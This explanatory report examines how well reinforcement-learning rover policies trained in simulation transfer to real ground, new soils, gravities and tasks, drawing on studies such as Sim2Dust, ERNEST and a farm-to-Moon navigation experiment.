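# How far rover planners trained by reinforcement learning generalise to other unstructured environments

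## What is a rover planner, and what would it mean for one to generalise?

A planetary rover is a wheeled robot that explores the surface of the Moon or Mars. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover there in real time, and the rover must make some driving decisions itself. The ground is an unstructured environment, with no roads, markings or reliable map, and its soil and rocks vary unpredictably. Researchers now train some rover software for such ground by reinforcement learning, in which it improves through trial and error, mostly in simulation.

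If one of these programs learns to cross simulated Martian or lunar ground well, it might also cope with a different crater or different soil, or even drive a different vehicle through a ploughed field or a collapsed building. Some researchers already plan for generalisation to be limited. *Adaptive Policy Switching of Two-Wheeled Differential Robots for Traversing over Diverse Terrains* (2026) sets a long-term goal of preparing a pool of learned policies for various terrains, with the robot switching between them as it drives.

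In this report, a planner is the part of a system that chooses a route or a sequence of actions before the rover carries it out, and a controller is the part that turns a chosen path into wheel and joint commands. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built Perseverance and runs its mission, "rover planner" refers to a person.

### Reinforcement learning on a slipping rover

*Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning under Evolving Hidden Disturbances* (2023) contains about as simple a rover problem as one could ask for. A rover starts from rest and should drive straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second while its wheels slip. At each control step the software receives an observation, namely the errors in forward speed ($e_v$) and turning rate ($e_\omega$). It responds with an action, which is a commanded forward speed and a commanded turning rate. It then receives a reward:

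$$r_t = -(e_v^2 + e_\omega^2)$$

The reward is at most zero, and every error lowers it. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and training adjusts it to raise the reward.

Training aims to maximise the total reward over a whole run, because an action that increases the reward now can reduce later rewards by more. For example, a rover that drives fast into soft sand keeps its speed for a moment and then gets stuck. The usual total is the discounted return, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

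The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a tuple $(S, A, R, T, p)$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ is the set of actions. $R$ is the reward function, $T$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and $p$ gives the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the rover got there.

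The slipping rover's observations do not include how much it slips. Suppose the wheels lose a fifth of their motion to loose soil (an invented figure). To travel at 0.5 metres per second, the rover must then command 0.625, whereas on firm ground it must command 0.5. The speed error is zero in both cases once the rover reaches the target speed, so the same observation requires two different commands. A policy that receives only the current error cannot get both right, but one that also receives its recent commands and errors can estimate the slip. Problems with hidden state like this are called partially observable Markov decision processes, and they include most real driving.

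### Four levels of decision

A rover has to decide what to do each day, where to drive, how to get around the rocks on the way, and how to turn its wheels. Perseverance, which landed in Mars's Jezero Crater in February 2021, uses quite different methods for these decisions.

Scheduling is the top level of rover planning. Software called the Onboard Planner has adjusted the rover's timetable on Mars since 5 October 2023, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a "priority-first non backtracking scheduler". It considers the day's activities one at a time and looks for time slots that satisfy each activity's constraints. It then checks whether the schedule also has room for heating the motors and instruments and for the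 sleep periods that save the battery. If everything fits, it places the activity and does not move it again while building that schedule. The scheduler runs again when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends early or late, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025). The Onboard Planner schedules drives along with other activities, but it does not work out how to drive anywhere.

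JPL's human rover planners usually set a route's waypoints by hand, but *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that generative AI set them for two drives in December 2025.

Between waypoints the rover can avoid hazards by itself with AutoNav, whose current version has the name ENav. Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, lay out its cycle:

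1. Stereo cameras photograph the ground, and ENav turns the images into a grid of heights around the rover.
2. From the heights it computes a coarser map of costs. Tilted or rough cells cost more, and cells inside keep-out zones drawn by human operators cost infinitely much.
3. It lists candidate paths. The default in the simulations was 14 choices of turn on the spot (including no turn), then 11 possible three-metre arcs, then 11 more, which makes 1,694 paths.
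4. It ranks the paths by driving time, terrain cost and an estimate of the cost that remains from the path's end to the goal.
5. Starting with the cheapest, it runs a slower safety check, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), which puts bounds on the rover's tilt, its suspension angles and the clearance under its belly.
6. The rover drives only the first metre of the best path that passes, or the first 30 degrees of a turn, and the cycle begins again.

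The share of driving this accounts for depends on how one counts. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) states that Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. Its breakdown by drive mode puts 75% of the distance in the mode that steers around hazards and 23% in a mode that only follows the path sent from Earth.

Wheel control is the lowest level. Perseverance cannot steer while it drives, so its controller sets the wheels for an arc of fixed curvature, and motor software carries out the motion.

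The Onboard Planner and ENav both search through options under priorities, costs and limits that people have set, and neither is a reinforcement learning policy. Chien (2026), in the abstract of a later talk also titled *Trusted AI on Mars*, describes the Onboard Planner as a "search-based AI system". Abcouwer and colleagues tried adding a neural network to ENav to predict which paths ACE would reject. That network learned from labelled examples rather than reward, it ran only in simulation, and every path still had to pass ACE. Perseverance's record on Mars is therefore not evidence for or against learned policies.

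Much of the reinforcement learning research called "rover navigation" is about controlling the wheels. In *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension* (2026), Bouton, Hasseler and colleagues trained a policy for ERNEST, a four-wheeled rover concept that can shift its weight between its wheels. *Explore Where It Matters* (2026) gives the inputs and outputs of a policy for the same type of suspension. The policy receives 241 numbers: the rover's position and heading, the angles of its body and suspension, the forces and torques at the wheels, and 210 ground heights that reach about 1.2 metres ahead. It outputs a forward speed and two suspension angles. Its reward gives the largest weight, 50, to forward progress and a weight of 2.5 to the penalty for straying sideways.

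A policy like that cannot choose a route, because it has no map and its reward is for moving forward, not for reaching a destination. In *MarsExplorer* (Koutras, 2021), by contrast, the task is to explore and cover unknown terrain. In *A Novel Deep Neural Network Architecture for Mars Visual Navigation* (2018), the rover moves in one of eight compass directions and scores +1 for reaching its target and −1 otherwise. That system learned by imitating known best moves, although the problem has the form of a Markov decision process. An agent that only chooses compass directions has learned nothing about sinking into sand. Success at one level of decision-making therefore tells us very little about success at another, and we can't check whether a rover policy generalises until we know which decisions it makes.

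### What changes when the setting changes

To talk about new settings at all, Kirk and colleagues use a contextual Markov decision process. It adds a context, $c$, which stands for whatever can differ between environments: the map, the soil, the gravity, the lighting. Each value of $c$ picks out one ordinary Markov decision process with its own starting states, dynamics, observations and reward. The context stays fixed during a run and may change between runs. Training uses one set of contexts, $C_{train}$, and testing uses another, $C_{test}$. If $J(\pi, C)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, averaged over the contexts in $C$, then the generalisation gap is

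$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{train}) - J(\pi, C_{test})$$

Suppose the slipping rover trains only on soil where its wheels lose a fifth of their motion, and it learns the crudest policy that works there, which is to always command 0.625 metres per second. Once up to speed, it travels at exactly 0.5 metres per second and its reward is 0 per step. On firm ground the same command produces 0.625 metres per second, an error of 0.125, and the reward is about −0.016 per step, so the gap is about 0.016 per step.

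A rover that never moves earns a reward of −0.25 per step on every soil, so its gap is zero even though it is useless. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about a policy that acts at random, and they recommend reading the gap only alongside the test score. The gap also misleads when the test environments are easier than the training ones, or when the two sets use different reward scales.

Whether the policy has access to the context matters too. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes context-oblivious policies, which have to settle on behaviour that works on average, from context-aware ones, which measure or infer the context and adjust to it. He also objects to treating context as fixed for a whole run, because it can change partway through, as when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass. A rover's context changes in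 the same way when it drives from bedrock onto sand.

### Five steps away from home

"A different environment" can mean anything from a fresh arrangement of rocks to another machine with another job. It helps to order the changes roughly by distance from training:

1. A new map. The rocks and slopes lie elsewhere, and the soil, sensors, vehicle and goal stay the same. Formally, only the starting state differs.
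2. New soil or gravity. The same command now produces a different motion, so the transition function $T$ differs.
3. A new appearance or sensor. The ground responds as before, but the observations differ, because of dust or low sun or another camera.
4. A new robot body. A heavier rover with the same controls is one more change in dynamics. A body with different joints needs different actions, and then the formalism itself stops fitting, since Kirk and colleagues and Biedenkapp all hold the set of actions fixed.
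5. A new task. The reward differs, and the policy usually needs some indication of the new goal.

The order is only a rule of thumb, since a drastic change of soil can easily be worse than a slight change of body. The steps can also occur separately, and Perseverance has met two of them that way. Maimone and colleagues describe a slope named Summerland Trail that looked just like ground Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before but was far looser, and drive after drive stopped on a fault. Near Lookout Hill, by contrast, the ground was firm but had so few visual features that the software that tracks them to measure motion kept failing. One 75-metre stretch produced 42% of all such failures in the mission up to December 2025. These were hand-engineered systems, but a learned policy would face the same two changes.

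Research covers the steps unevenly. Of the 55 test environments Kirk and colleagues catalogue, 42 vary the starting state, 19 vary the dynamics, and only one varies the dynamics alone. They attribute this largely to convenience, since rearranging objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Their table lists MarsExplorer as varying only the starting state, so a good score there supports only a claim about new maps. Moving from simulation to a physical robot usually changes both the dynamics and the observations, and moving a Mars policy to a farm could well involve all five steps at once.

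To interpret a result, readers need to know what happened to the policy between training and test. In zero-shot transfer, the policy runs in the new setting with no further training. Kirk and colleagues include policies with memory that adjust themselves within a single run, such as a rover that infers slip from its recent commands, because their training is over. Adaptation means using data from the new setting to change the policy, or a model it relies on, during deployment. Retraining means going back to the simulator, putting in the new soil, body or reward, and training again. Retraining can be a good way to get a working robot. Although it is often reported as generalisation, it shows that the training method works in a second setting, without testing the original policy there.

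## How are rover policies trained, and do they work on real ground?

Reinforcement learning takes a very large number of trials, and in many of them the rover gets stuck or tips over. This makes training on Mars impractical, so researchers train rover policies in simulation and then copy them to a physical robot. The policies usually perform worse on the robot because simulated wheels, sensors and ground never exactly match the real ones. This drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

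In *Teacher-Student Reinforcement Learning for Mapless Navigation using a Planetary Space Rover*, Mortensen, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) trained a six-wheeled rover to reach a goal among rocks. In simulation, their final policy succeeded in 91% of runs on terrain with large rocks, but the physical rover had trouble with any obstacle directly in front of it. The team therefore discarded those tests and compared its policies on flat, empty ground. Two later projects did much better, one with a small rover on gravel and one with JPL's ERNEST on rocks and sand.

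### Following a moving point over gravel

*Sim2Dust* (Orsula, Geist and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower task, in which the rover has to stay on a target moving over the ground and face the same way as the target. The policy is therefore a controller rather than a planner.

The policy runs 25 times a second. Its four inputs are the target's two coordinates relative to the rover and the sine and cosine of the difference in heading. It outputs a forward speed of up to 40 cm/s and a turning rate of up to 60° per second. None of the inputs describes the ground, so the policy can't steer around a rock or prepare for a dip, and can only correct the rover's course after the ground has changed it.

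When the rover is far from the target, the main terms in the reward are a penalty for distance and a bonus for pointing towards the target. As it gets close, the reward depends mostly on accurate position and heading. Once the rover is aligned, it also earns a bonus for keeping its commands steady. A small penalty discourages sudden changes of command at every stage.

Orsula and colleagues train their policies in a simulator called Space Robotics Bench, which runs 512 copies of the rover in parallel, each with its own moving target. They vary the simulation in two ways.

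Domain randomisation varies the physics, noise and delays so that the policy does not depend on one setting. Each run starts with a different gravity vector and a slight shift in the rover's frame of reference, which imitates manufacturing and calibration errors. The position reading has a constant error throughout the run (standard deviation 1 cm and 2.5°) and a smaller new error at each step. Observations arrive up to 40 milliseconds late, and commands take effect up to 120 milliseconds late. At top speed the rover travels almost 5 cm in 120 milliseconds, so a policy that ignored the delay would keep overshooting.

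A procedural generation program creates the terrain by starting with a plain surface and displacing it with smooth random waves to make hills. It then adds finer layers of noise, one of which forms crater rims, and scatters boulders and rocks on top. It also randomizes the settings of every layer, so each of the 512 rovers can have its own landscape. All of these landscapes are rigid, so the policy learned to drive on gravel without training on simulated gravel.

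The researchers ran the policies without further training (zero-shot) on a real Leo Rover, a four-wheeled robot with 29.5 cm between its axles. It drove in LunaLab, a hall at the University of Luxembourg with 20 tons of basalt gravel. For each method, the researchers trained five policies from different random seeds and deployed the one with the median final score in simulation.

### PPO and DreamerV3

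The largest difference in the results came from the learning algorithm. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the usual choice, and Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, call it the de facto approach for moving policies from simulation to robots. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then makes the actions that turned out well more likely. To keep a single batch from changing the policy too much, it maximises a clipped objective:

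$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

$A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Orsula and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so raising a good action's probability more than 20% above its old value adds nothing further to the objective. After the update, PPO discards the batch and collects another.

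DreamerV3 trains a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions, on stored experience. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the world model learns to predict the next reward, whether the run continues, and the next latent state, which is a compressed description of the situation. The policy then trains entirely on sequences that the world model generates, so DreamerV3 learns more from each simulator step. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, reports good results on over 150 tasks with the same settings.

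With the target moving at 15 cm/s, PPO's average position error on the gravel was 13.7 cm, nearly half the rover's wheelbase, and its heading error was 8.6°. DreamerV3's errors were 3.3 cm and 1.9°. A version of PPO with memory had a position error of 11.2 cm, and TD3, another standard algorithm, had one of 11.6 cm. DreamerV3 needed 20 million simulation steps, compared with 100 million for PPO, but each step took more computation, and training took 17.5 hours, compared with 13.5 for PPO.

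DreamerV3 also scored higher in simulation, so some of its lead on the gravel probably comes from having learned the task better rather than from better transfer. Orsula and colleagues report simulation results as total reward and hardware results as tracking error, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a generalisation gap.

### How much randomisation and varied terrain help

Orsula and colleagues then kept DreamerV3 and changed the training environments. These are the errors on the real gravel:

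| Training environments | Target at 5 cm/s | Target at 15 cm/s | Target at 25 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One terrain, no randomisation | 3.4 cm, 4.2° | 4.2 cm, 6.8° | 4.4 cm, 7.1° |
| Domain randomisation | 2.5 cm, 1.6° | 3.3 cm, 2.3° | 4.1 cm, 2.9° |
| Domain randomisation and varied terrain | 2.3 cm, 1.7° | 3.3 cm, 1.9° | 3.6 cm, 2.3° |

Domain randomisation accounted for most of the improvement, especially in heading. At 25 cm/s it cut the heading error from 7.1° to 2.9°, and varied terrain reduced it further to 2.3°. At the lower speeds, varied terrain made very little difference. Each row comes from one deployed policy in one hall, so differences of a few millimetres or tenths of a degree may not be meaningful.

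The policy trained on a single terrain had a position error of 4.2 cm at 15 cm/s, less than a third of the error of the PPO policy trained on 512 different terrains, although the paper states that the single-terrain policy "fails to generalize to the real world". The choice of algorithm affected position error far more than the variety of training terrains did.

*Space Robotics Bench* (2025), the same group's paper on the simulator, attributes an even larger improvement to varied terrain. It reports 21% lower position error and 72% lower heading error for a "procedural" policy than for a "static" one. However, the errors it quotes at 15 cm/s are identical to those in the top and bottom rows of the table above, and those rows differ in domain randomisation as well as terrain. At that speed, the policy in the middle row, trained with domain randomisation but without varied terrain, already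 shows all of the improvement in position and about nine-tenths of the improvement in heading.

Naik and colleagues provide independent evidence that randomisation matters, from tests of a four-legged robot in an indoor lunar-style yard in Ottawa. They trained one walking policy with no randomisation, one with varied friction and body measurements, and one on slopes of up to 20°. All three managed flat ground about equally well, but this did not predict how they would perform when the robot had to walk across the side of an incline. There, the robot fell in nine of ten trials with the unrandomised policy and in some trials with the friction policy. With the slope policy, it either got across or stopped partway and stood still, perhaps because training had penalised falls. Randomisation helped most when it covered the feature that changed.

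### 82 hours of simulated grains

Further training on simulated grains did not consistently reduce the rover's position error on real gravel. Orsula and colleagues took their best policy, which had been trained on a rigid floor, and trained it for another 82 hours on simulated terrain made of millions of separate particles. The error fell from 2.3 to 2.2 cm at 5 cm/s, stayed at 3.3 cm at 15 cm/s, and rose from 3.6 to 4.3 cm at 25 cm/s.

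This is largely because simulating particles is slow. *Space Robotics Bench* reports around 15,000 simulation steps per second for most driving and arm tasks, but around 40 for a digging task with particles, however many copies run at once. In 82 hours, the policy got only one million extra steps, a twentieth of its original training, in eight environments instead of 512. Orsula and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to those eight and lost some of what it had learned from the varied terrain. They add that the particles may not reproduce fast driving accurately either. At low speed, there was also little error left to remove. The experiment shows that a small amount of extra training with particles was not worth the computing time for this task, but it does not show what the same physics would do at the scale of the original training.

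### What the rover was told about its position

The errors of 2 to 4 cm depend on an external motion-capture system, which a rover on the Moon would not have. The system tracked the Leo Rover and supplied its position and heading, so the experiment measured how well the policy drives when the rover's location is almost exactly known.

When the team trained a policy that also used a depth camera on the rover, the position error at 15 cm/s rose from 3.3 to 9.2 cm and the heading error from 1.9° to 6.5°. The real camera's depth images of basalt were noisy and had large gaps, unlike the clean images in simulation. Training with randomised physics and varied terrain did not prepare the policy for sensor errors that the simulator left out. This is the paper's most worrying result for mission planners, because a rover on its own has to rely on such sensors.

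On hardware, DreamerV3's raw commands made the rover jerk about three times as much as filtered commands did, which would wear out motors on a long mission. Averaging the last five commands removed 67% of the jerk and raised the error at 15 cm/s only slightly, to 3.7 cm. A different filter with a longer window delayed the commands so much that at 25 cm/s the position error reached 64.9 cm.

### ERNEST's suspension and its controller

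Bouton and colleagues ran everything onboard ERNEST, a 75 kg rover, without motion capture. The rover estimates its position from stereo cameras and a motion sensor, builds a height map of the ground ahead, and follows a route that people laid out as a series of straight lines.

The rover's front axle is mounted on two motorised joints. The yaw joint swings the axle left and right, which steers the rover and can also move one front wheel ahead of the other. The roll joint twists the axle, which shifts weight from one diagonal pair of wheels to the other. Together, the joints can lift any single wheel.

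The policy sets the forward speed and the speeds of the two joints, twice a second. Its 45 inputs include the rover's deviation from the path, its tilt, 24 force and torque readings from above the wheels, and the ground height at 12 points. The reward is

$$R = 2\,\frac{\Delta s}{\Delta t} - 0.1\,\delta^2 - 10^{-4}\,|\tau|$$

where $\Delta s$ is progress along the path in one control step of $\Delta t = 0.5$ seconds, $\delta$ is the sideways distance from the path in metres, and $\tau$ is the torque in the roll joint. At the top speed of 0.2 m/s the progress term is worth 0.4, and being a full metre off the path costs 0.1. The reward thus leaves the policy plenty of freedom to wander a little if that keeps the rover moving.

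### Simulating soft soil cheaply

Unlike the Leo Rover's policy, ERNEST's trained on simulated soft soil. The simulator uses the Bekker–Wong model, a set of formulas that engineers fit to measurements of real soil. At its core is a relation between the pressure $p$ under a wheel and the depth $z$ to which the wheel sinks:

$$p = \left(\frac{k_c}{b} + k_\phi\right) z^n$$

Here $b$ is the wheel's width, and $k_c$, $k_\phi$ and $n$ describe the soil. For the imitation Mars soil in most of the training, $n$ is 1.3, so sinking twice as deep takes about two and a half times the pressure. A companion formula gives the shear stress $\tau_s$ with which the soil resists a turning wheel:

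$$\tau_s = (c + p\tan\phi)\left(1 - e^{-j/K}\right)$$

$c$ is the soil's cohesion, $\phi$ its friction angle, $j$ the distance the wheel has dragged the soil, and $K$ a constant. As the wheel slips further, its grip rises and levels off at $c + p\tan\phi$.

A computer can evaluate these formulas faster than real time. The alternatives are slower. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Using physics-based simulation towards eliminating empiricism in extraterrestrial terramechanics applications*, report that treating the soil as a continuous, flowing material can take as little as 30 to 150 seconds of computing per simulated second, while tracking individual grains takes 3,000 to 15,000 seconds.

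The formulas simplify both the ground and the wheels. In ERNEST's simulator the ground never changes shape, so the rear wheels meet fresh soil where the front wheels have just driven. The rover cannot dig itself into a rut, which makes training too easy, or flatten a ridge, which makes it too hard. Bouton and colleagues recognised early on that this was a significant source of the sim-to-real gap. The formulas also assume a rigid wheel, whereas ERNEST's wheels are flexible meshes of steel springs. To match pulling tests on dry sand, the team had to raise $n$ from 1.1 to 1.9. For the Mars soil they used published values without tuning them.

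Hu and colleagues add that the model works well only when the wheels sink and slip little and have no large treads. A rover in trouble on a sandy slope sinks and slips a lot, so accurate simulation of the sand could not explain any success ERNEST's policy had there.

### From four specialists to one controller

After training one policy on every kind of terrain at once failed, Bouton and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of four terrains: rocks, steps, sand ripples and slopes. This took 24 simulations, which ran for about a day on a computing cluster. Their algorithm, TD3, can learn from experience that other policies generated, so they pooled the last million transitions from each policy and trained a new network on the combined data. That final stage took about 15 minutes, and the resulting network handled all four terrains.

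The team mostly randomised the terrain's shape. Slopes ranged from 15° to 30°, steps from 20 to 30 cm high, and ripples from 10 to 30 cm. They also varied the friction on hard obstacles and added noise to the force readings. Their list of randomised settings does not include soil properties.

### ERNEST on rocks and sand

The same network then drove the physical rover over all four types of terrain, again zero-shot. The rover crossed a rock field, climbed a step as high as a wheel, and got over sand ripples by planting one front wheel beyond the crest and pulling the rest of its body over.

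The clearest measurements come from a 20° slope of imitation Mars soil, where Bouton and colleagues compared a rover using the controller to the same rover with its active suspension switched off. On dry sand, the passive rover lost 82% of the distance its wheels should have carried it, while the controlled rover lost 43%. The controlled rover also used 37% less energy per metre, despite running two more motors. On wet sand, the passive rover got stuck, while the controlled rover lost 30%. Wet sand was outside the training conditions, so this is a modest case of generalisation to new soil.

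ERNEST also crossed an obstacle it had not trained on, a row of rocks known as a Bickler trap. A passive rover gets its front wheels over the row but cannot pull its rear wheels up, and when it reverses, its front wheels cannot climb back over. The learned controller swung the axle to put one rear wheel on top of the row, then shifted the load to lift the last wheel over.

Bouton and colleagues give no number of attempts or success rate for the obstacles, so the videos of the rover climbing don't show how reliably it climbs. Their comparison with a passive suspension measures the combined benefit of the motors and the learned policy. On sand, the policy uses a crawling gait that engineers had already worked out on paper, and a hand-written version might have done as well.

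The policy was zero-shot in the sense that the final network received no training on the real rover, but tests on that rover shaped its design. An earlier version tended to get stuck repeating the same movements on soft soil, and adding the current command to the policy's inputs greatly reduced the problem. The team also weighed the rover in many poses and squeezed its wheels to measure their stiffness, then put the results into the simulator, which ties the policy closely to that one machine.

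### Earth's gravity

All of these tests took place on Earth. Lower gravity, such as the Moon's, makes a rover lighter, but it also presses the soil grains together less, so the soil gives way more easily. Engineers often imitate the Moon by testing a lightened copy of a rover on Earth, but Hu and colleagues argue that this gives overly optimistic results. In their simulations of one soil, a 73 kg test copy of NASA's lunar rover VIPER climbed a 30° slope on Earth with about 42% slip. The 440 kg rover on the Moon slipped about 85%, enough to risk digging itself in.

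The Leo Rover and ERNEST drove at their normal weight, which may be the better test. When Hu and colleagues simulated a rover with the same mass under both gravities, its slip on a given slope hardly changed. But that finding applies to steady driving on soil without cohesion, and it may not hold for ERNEST, whose controller constantly shifts weight and changes speed. The randomised gravity in *Space Robotics Bench* doesn't settle the matter either, because it varies by only 0.01 m/s² around 1.62 in the Moon setting and 0.03 around 9.81 in the Earth setting. A policy trained in one setting therefore never experiences the other's gravity.

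Orsula et al. and Bouton et al. each showed that a policy can transfer from simulation to reality when the task and vehicle stay the same. This is a considerable advance on the rover that could not get past a rock in 2023. But neither team tested its policy on a different vehicle or task, or moved it between settings as different as farmland and the Moon, and neither policy learned on site.

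## Does a policy trained in one setting work in a different one?

Two research groups expect their rover software to be useful on Earth, but neither tested this. In *PPMC RL Training Algorithm*, Blum and Yoshida (2020) name disaster aid as a future use alongside space exploration. In *Point Cloud-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation of a Robotic Rover*, Mustich, Festa and colleagues (2023) believe that their planetary navigation software would need only minimal changes for similar tasks in open fields.

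As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested a policy trained on rover terrain in a mine, a forest or a disaster site without further training. Physical tests have stayed on planetary-type ground in the work of Bouton and colleagues, Orsula and colleagues, and Aalborg University, whose *Autonomous Space Rover Navigation With RL* describes tests in a Mars laboratory. The closest experiment transferred a policy in the other direction, from a farm to a simulated Moon.

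### Reusing a method and reusing a policy

Some of the optimism comes from results about training methods. PPMC (Path Planning and Motion Control) is a training procedure that gives a simulated robot two random waypoints per episode and rewards it for moving towards the current one. Its first version trained a four-legged robot on flat ground. In 2020 Blum and Yoshida applied it to CLOVER, a small four-wheeled rover, and concluded that the algorithm works whatever the robot's structure.

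That conclusion applies only to the algorithm, because the walking robot's policy controlled eight motors and could not have run on the CLOVER rover, which has two. Blum and Yoshida trained a new policy from scratch, after changing its inputs and moving the training area.

In simulation, CLOVER trained on one bumpy map and then drove on a flatter map and a bumpier one without further training. It passed through both waypoints in all 360 trials, 120 on each of the three maps. The policy did transfer, but only to settings similar to the one it trained in. It had no sensor for the ground ahead, and all three maps used the same four pairs of waypoints, so the test measured whether the rover kept heading for a point as the bumps under it changed.

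The difference matters when a robot is needed at a new site, because retraining requires a simulator that resembles the site, and one is unlikely to exist for a building that has just collapsed.

Mustich and colleagues present a training environment but no results from a trained agent. Their design looks more portable than most because the learned part only picks the next point to drive to, a few metres away at most, and a separate controller moves the wheels. In principle, the planner could be paired with another vehicle's controller, but their requirements cover use on other robots only "after a proper retraining".

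### From a farm to a simulated Moon

Santra, Robbins and Yoshida (2025), in *Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cross-Domain Navigation*, trained a policy for Adam, a rover that the Japanese company KisuiTech makes for carrying harvested produce out of orchards. Adam is 1.89 metres long and 1.12 metres wide, and it steers by turning its two left wheels and two right wheels at different speeds.

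Each simulated training area was a 15-metre square with ten trees in random places. The rover had to get within half a metre of a goal. An episode failed if the rover hit an obstacle, left the square or ran out of time. Training used PPO, with eight areas running in parallel.

The researchers then took the best saved version of the policy and ran it in a lunar scene with no further training:

| | Farm training | Lunar test |
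|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Trees | Grey boulders slightly shorter than the rover |
| Ground colour | Farm-like | Grey, close to the colour of the boulders |
| Gravity | Earth's | 1.62 m/s² |
| Friction coefficient | Not given | 0.45 |
| Goal | Random position | One fixed position, outside the areas the rover had driven through |
| Robot | Adam | Adam |
| Task | Reach the goal, avoid obstacles | The same |
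| Terrain generator | Random bumps of 3 to 7 cm | The same |

The map, dynamics and appearance all changed at once, while the robot's body and task stayed the same. This version of the Moon was also fairly easy to drive on, because its ground was rigid and the rover could slide but not sink.

The change of colour probably tested the obstacle detection step more than the policy, because the policy does not receive camera images. It receives 12 numbers: the rover's coordinates, its distance from the goal along two axes, two angles, four wheel speeds, and two signals that indicate an obstacle in front or behind. If a tree and a boulder both trigger the same signal, the policy gets the same input from each. The new goal position may have been a harder test of the policy, because its inputs include the rover's coordinates, some of which would not have come up in training.

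On level ground, a wheeled vehicle can brake no harder than its friction coefficient times gravity. With a coefficient of 0.45 and lunar gravity of 1.62 m/s², that limit is about 0.73 m/s². From an illustrative speed of 1 m/s, Adam would need about 0.69 metres to stop, compared with 0.11 metres on Earth with the same friction. A policy that learned on the farm how late it could turn away from a tree might well turn too late to avoid a boulder in lunar gravity.

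### How good is 47%?

The policy's success rate averaged 46.69% over ten lunar runs and reached 73.33% in the best run. Santra and colleagues conclude that their policies "retain a high level of effectiveness".

The paper doesn't give the policy's success rate on the farm, so we can't judge how much of its performance it retained on the Moon. The team followed training by counting spikes in the average reward, each of which marked a rover reaching its goal. They describe long stretches of success interrupted by loops in which a rover kept driving into the same obstacle. If the policy succeeded half the time on the farm, its success rate would have fallen by about 3 points on the Moon, compared with about 48 points if it succeeded 95% of the time.

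There is no classical planner for comparison either, nor even a simple rule such as "drive straight at the goal". A rough estimate suggests that this rule might do quite well. Suppose the route is 10 metres long and each boulder is 0.7 metres wide. A rover 1.12 metres wide then hits any boulder whose centre lies in a strip 1.82 metres wide, which has an area of 18.2 square metres. With ten boulders scattered at random over 225 square metres, the chance that the strip is empty is

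$$\left(1 - \frac{18.2}{225}\right)^{10} \approx 0.43$$

The route length and boulder width are guesses, and other reasonable guesses would change the estimate by about ten points. A success rate of 47% on a map this open is only weak evidence that Adam's policy avoided obstacles, though the estimate doesn't show that it ignored them.

Santra and colleagues write that the rovers avoided the obstacles in all cases, but also that obstacles near the start caused a disproportionate number of failures because a collision resets the rover immediately. These statements can't both be literally true. More than half of the attempts failed, and if none of them ended in a collision, the rovers must have left the square or run out of time. The paper doesn't break the failures down by cause.

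The spread between runs is easier to interpret. The shortest run contained 169 successes and failures. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of a run's success rate would be at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.467 \times 0.533}{169}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 percentage points. The best run was 26.6 points above the average, which is about seven standard errors, so luck in individual attempts is not a plausible explanation. Something must have differed between the runs. The obstacles were in new positions each time, and Santra and colleagues themselves report that the placement of the obstacles and the starting point had a significant effect. Layout probably explains much of the spread.

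This also makes the average less certain than it would be if all 1,690 attempts were independent. Attempts that share a layout tend to succeed or fail together, so the experiment may be closer to ten samples than to 1,690. Even if the other nine runs had all scored the same, the standard error of the ten-run average would be about 3 points, and larger if they varied.

The study shows that a farm-trained policy sometimes reached its goal in a simulated lunar scene. It tests transfer only from farming to space, although the paper presents transfer between the two as two-way.

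### Transfer in one direction only

If a policy trained in one setting works in a second, that is poor evidence that a policy trained in the second will work in the first. In *Do Earth-Trained Humanoid Controllers Walk on the Moon?*, Casadesus Vila, Deevi and Gao (2026) demonstrate this most clearly. They trained controllers for a simulated 33 kg walking humanoid under Earth's gravity or the Moon's, then tested each under both.

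On flat, rigid ground, the Earth-trained policies kept the robot upright in every ten-second episode under Earth gravity and in 64% to 75% of episodes under lunar gravity. Falls were still occurring under lunar gravity when the episodes ended, so a longer test would have given lower figures. The Moon-trained policies kept the robot upright in 95% to 100% of lunar episodes and in none on Earth. With most of them, the robot fell within two seconds, before it had been commanded to walk. With nearly all of them, the ankles reached their torque limits, probably because the robot was too heavy on Earth to hold the crouch it had learned.

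A four-wheeled rover does not need strength to stand still, so it is unlikely to fail this dramatically. But the farm rover moved from higher gravity to lower, which was the easier direction for the humanoid. A lunar rover policy used on a farm would operate in higher gravity than it was trained for.

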